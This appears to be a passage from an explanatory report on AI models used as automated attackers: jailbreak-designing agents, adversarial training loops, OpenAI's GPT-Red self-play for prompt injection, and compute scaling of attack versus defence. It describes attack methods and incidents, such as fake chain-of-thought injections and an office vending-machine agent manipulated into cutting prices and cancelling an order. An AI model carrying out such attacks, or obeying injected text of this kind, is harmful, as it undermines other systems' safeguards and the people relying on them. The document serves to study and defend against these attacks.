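Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claudini experiments. The table shows the loss of each agent's best algorithm on random sequences unseen during development. Lower loss is better. GPT-5.5's result excludes an unintended shortcut.

| Algorithm's designer | Loss on new sequences |
|---|---|
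| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| People, with automatic tuning | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 |

Kimi K2.6 also led on the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, with a 92% success rate compared with 84% for Opus, and both reached 100% on the larger version. GLM-5.1 did worse than the tuned human designs, so willingness alone was not enough to beat them. For this task, at least one model that anyone could download was as useful as a leading closed model of the time.

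More capable closed agents may still have an advantage on other tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max as the researcher, success against agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro fell on three benchmarks, from 85.6% to 70.0%, from 37.5% to 33.9% and from 59.2% to 53.1%. The Qwen version still matched or beat all four earlier methods in the comparison. Lacking access to the best agent therefore reduces an attacker's success much less than lacking a good method.

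Many attackers therefore already have no need to jailbreak a closed model first. Doing so is still worthwhile when its extra ability decides whether an attack works, which is most likely against well-defended targets. It is also useful to developers who want to know whether their own model could serve as an attacker. For everyone else, a capable model that cooperates is simpler to use than one that might start refusing halfway through an attack, and a provider cannot block a copy running on someone else's computers.

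Stricter refusal training in future agents would also not disable existing attack programs. RedDarwin's frozen methods worked on new targets even before Kimi K3 adapted them to individual requests. Some of these programs call a helper model to prepare text, but they no longer need an agent that will agree to invent an attack.

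## Attacker models as a means of defence

An attack program that breaks a model is also useful to the company that made the model, because each successful attack can become a training example. In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model, trains it to handle those attacks properly and then attacks it again. Unlike the fixed instruction that Hagendorff and colleagues attached to every message, this changes the target itself. With an attacker model, the loop has four steps:

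1. The attacker writes attacks on the current version of the target.
2. A judge model or a program checks which ones worked.
3. The developer trains the target on the attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Ordinary tasks go into the same training, so that the target does not learn to refuse everything.
4. The attacker starts again on the improved target.

If the attacker never changes, the target may learn to recognise little more than that attacker's usual patterns. Developers can therefore train the attacker too, using reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

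### Why attackers repeat themselves

A reward for success alone pushes an attacker towards a single trick. Suppose trick k works with probability sₖ and the attacker uses it in a share wₖ of its attacks. Its expected reward is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

This sum is largest when the best trick gets all the weight, even if it works 96% of the time and the next best works 95% of the time. The target then trains against only that trick and stays vulnerable to the others.

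Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured this collapse at OpenAI and tried to prevent it. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo, starting from a model without safety training. Each attacker received a specific goal and an example request, then made a series of attempts. The reward was a product:

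R = success × closeness to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The reward counts closeness to the example only on the first attempt, and difference from earlier attempts only on later ones. The examples cover many subjects, so staying close to them keeps the attacks varied. The brevity term stops the attacker from padding an old attack with random text to make it look new. The terms are multiplied, so a low score on any one lowers the whole reward, although excessive length can cut it by at most half.

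In the full version of the method, the third term of the reward compares only the style of the attacks. Beutel and colleagues represented each attack as a list of numbers and removed the part that reflected its goal, so the attacker had to change its tactics to earn this part of the reward. In the table, a variety score near zero means the attacks were almost identical.

| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Variety overall | Variety of style |
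|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method lowered the success rate by 17 points but made the attacks far more varied. However, Beutel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the target's reply, whether or not the reply met the assigned goal. When they checked the goals, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained with goals and examples and 3% for those trained over several attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit any reply the filter would flag. The researchers also did not train GPT-4 Turbo on the attacks, so the experiment covers only the attacker's half of the loop.

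### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI used an attacker model for defence on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, which it described in July 2026. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The training focused on prompt injection, both indirect, through an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads, and direct, when a user tries to override the developer's instructions. It also covered jailbreaks, but to a lesser extent.

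The paper *GPT-Red* describes self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. In each round, the program picks a task, a target and a malicious goal, such as sending private data to an outside server. The attacker, GPT-Red, may edit only one tool result or a few unimportant files, as a real attacker might. It can test drafts on the target and sometimes sees everything the target did in response. It then submits a final attack, which the program inserts into the target's task.

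GPT-Red earns a reward only if the attack achieves its goal and obeys the restrictions. The target earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing its original task, since a target rewarded only for resisting could stop doing the task. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, which the attacker tries to raise and the target tries to lower. The program rejects jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only request a translation or similar change, because the target would add nothing new.

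In early runs with a single target, the attacker settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as happened with the simple reward in 2024. To fix this, OpenAI trained it against many targets with different strengths. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for weaknesses. In a test with nine targets, attacks that GPT-Red had found for one often failed on the others. Training the targets alongside the attacker also helped. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became good at beating the target it practised on but did worse against unfamiliar ones.

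A smaller controlled experiment compared the effects of training a target model against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model trained through self-play. The target trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This is the clearest evidence that training the attacker helps the defender, because OpenAI's production models differ in many other ways, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret.

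### Results before and after hardening

*GPT-Red*, OpenAI's web page on the project, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from a public competition and were not part of GPT-Red's training. The paper describes the measure as an average success rate, so the 13% may be the share of human attacks that worked, which would be lower than the share of scenarios people eventually broke. Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from testing its drafts. GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched the humans with a single untested attack and did much better when it could query the target.

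GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest reported gain was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the inserted text imitates the target's own reasoning so that the target treats it as its own earlier conclusion. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, and its direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

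GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. These included the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, several whole datasets and all tasks in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but these rates are still far below the 99.95% for direct injections. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped to train GPT-5.6's immediate predecessors, so a comparison with GPT-5.1 reflects several rounds of hardening and everything else OpenAI changed between the two models.

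The same attacker supplied the training attacks and ran many of the tests. It could adapt its prompts to GPT-5.6 during a test, but its own training had used only GPT-5.5 and earlier models as targets. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably find more successful attacks. OpenAI expects this too, since it plans to train each attacker on the latest, more robust targets.

GPT-5.6 Sol remained much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Kimi K3, using RedDarwin's methods, jailbroke it on every request. Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different tasks, and GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images. A target can evidently become very hard to attack in the way it has practised while remaining easy to attack in another.

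OpenAI also used automated attackers on the filters around GPT-5.6. It says this intensive red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the filters were then trained to cover. Consistent with this, FAR.AI tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through further training of the same kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of queries, which means the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If queries were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 queries would have fallen from about 98% to about 19%. Even a 0.21% failure rate could matter for an agent that reads thousands of web pages, though few pages contain an attack as good as GPT-Red's.

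Astra also resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models when they came from attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, including some that adapted over several turns. Holding these attackers out makes this a fairer test than GPT-Red's own injections. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that protect the model in use.

### What attack and defense cost

Whether hardening can keep up with attacks depends partly on the resources each side needs. Howe and colleagues measured this in controlled experiments presented at ICML 2025. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, and the strongest was GCG.

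In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. They favored recent attacks and those that had worked best. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

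Attackers gained steadily from computation too. On a logit scale, success rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the computation spent, κ, which means that

odds of success = c × κ^a,

where c and a depend on the model, task and attack. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds of success by 2^a. Training lowers the whole curve. In one test on Pythia, an attack that used a millionth of the target's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that cost ten times as much as that attack, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

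Howe and colleagues then calculated how much an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a logarithmic scale this relation is also close to a straight line, so

attack cost ∝ (training cost)^m.

For every model size studied, m was below 1. If m were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers therefore had the advantage when both sides increased their spending at the same rate.

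Larger models shifted the balance in the defender's favor. They learned more from each attacked example, although each example took more compute to process. For a given amount of training compute, attackers also needed more compute to reach the same success rate against them. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. Part of the effect arises because the attacks have to run the target, and a larger target takes more compute to run.

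The slope also leaves out how often each side must spend resources. A developer trains a model once and protects every user, while these experiments measure the resources an attacker needs for a single input. That is enough for someone who wants one harmful answer, but attacking thousands of inputs would take many times more resources unless the same string worked on many of them.

Training against one attack gave uneven protection from others. Models trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. Large models kept most of their resistance when the GCG string appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, while small models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string appeared at the beginning. GPT-5.6's weaker results on unfamiliar attacks show the same problem at a much larger scale.

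These experiments are only a rough guide to frontier models. The largest adversarially trained models had 11.6 billion parameters (Pythia) and 7 billion (Qwen). Most of the tests involved classifiers, and the attacks used strings of tokens instead of persuasion. The defenders had no filters, and the attacker was a fixed algorithm that did not learn between rounds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which applied a similar approach to Qwen2.5 chat models, found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of attack. The finding that attackers gain faster may therefore not hold for every model and method.

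### Whether models should refuse to attack

A developer that trains an attacker for its own use also has to decide whether its public models should do the same work for customers. The case for refusing is that customers could use the model to get around other models' safeguards. Once persuaded to act as an attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 91% of requests, so someone refused by GPT-4o could have used Claude to get the answer. A filter for dangerous information might also miss the attack, because the attacker's output is often only a persuasive message or some code.

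Refusals by attacker models hinder defensive testing. They affect academic researchers and independent auditors most, because companies such as OpenAI and Meta can run attacks with internal models that have no safety training.

Refusals also do little to stop an adversary who can run an open-weight model. The protection they add is roughly the difference between the best attacker that refuses and the best one that cooperates. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, with capability growing by one logit a year, a three-month lag lowers the attack success rate against a new target from 31% to 23%. If cooperative models lag that far behind the best ones, refusals would prevent about a quarter of the most determined adversaries' successful jailbreaks, but only for the first three months, until cooperative models caught up.

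The benefit is probably larger against casual users, who may not know how to run an open-weight model or may give up after a refusal. It is smaller if one saved conversation can get most models to attack, as in the J2 experiments, although some later refused to continue.

A model could also help with attacks that have harmless goals and refuse those that seek dangerous output, such as instructions for a weapon. Some of the Claudini attacks, for example, only had to make the target print a fixed word, which measures a weakness without producing anything dangerous. Allowing only harmless goals would preserve much of the defensive value, but a tester might later reuse the same method for a harmful goal, and such tests cannot show how a target handles the most dangerous requests.

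### Verified access and testing before release

Developers can also make the answer depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. The company has gone further in cybersecurity, where *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) introduces a model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Organizations can apply to use the model through a trusted-access program, and OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test.

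A similar program for jailbreak attackers could give auditors a capable model that cooperates, while the provider checked their identity and kept records of their work. Limiting the work to approved targets would be harder, because an attack often produces a piece of text that auditors could try on any other model. The provider could run the attack itself and hand over only a report, but a developer needs the successful prompts to train its model against them.

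OpenAI has chosen the most restrictive option for GPT-Red, keeping the attacker separate from its public models so that adversaries cannot use the skills it has learned. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the attacker works too well to release. Withholding it protects other companies' models as well as OpenAI's, but also prevents independent researchers from using it to check the robustness results.

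Access rules would be easier to set if developers measured a model's attack skill before releasing it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend tests of persuasion, and a direct test would have the model attack a fixed set of targets with a fixed number of queries. OpenAI has already done something close to this by comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. Keeping GPT-Red private therefore withholds only part of its attack skill.

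To be useful, a release test would have to record how often the model agrees to attack separately from how often its attacks succeed, and compare the model with the best attacker that anyone can download. For an open-weight model, the developer should run the test on a version with its refusals removed, because others can remove them within days of release.
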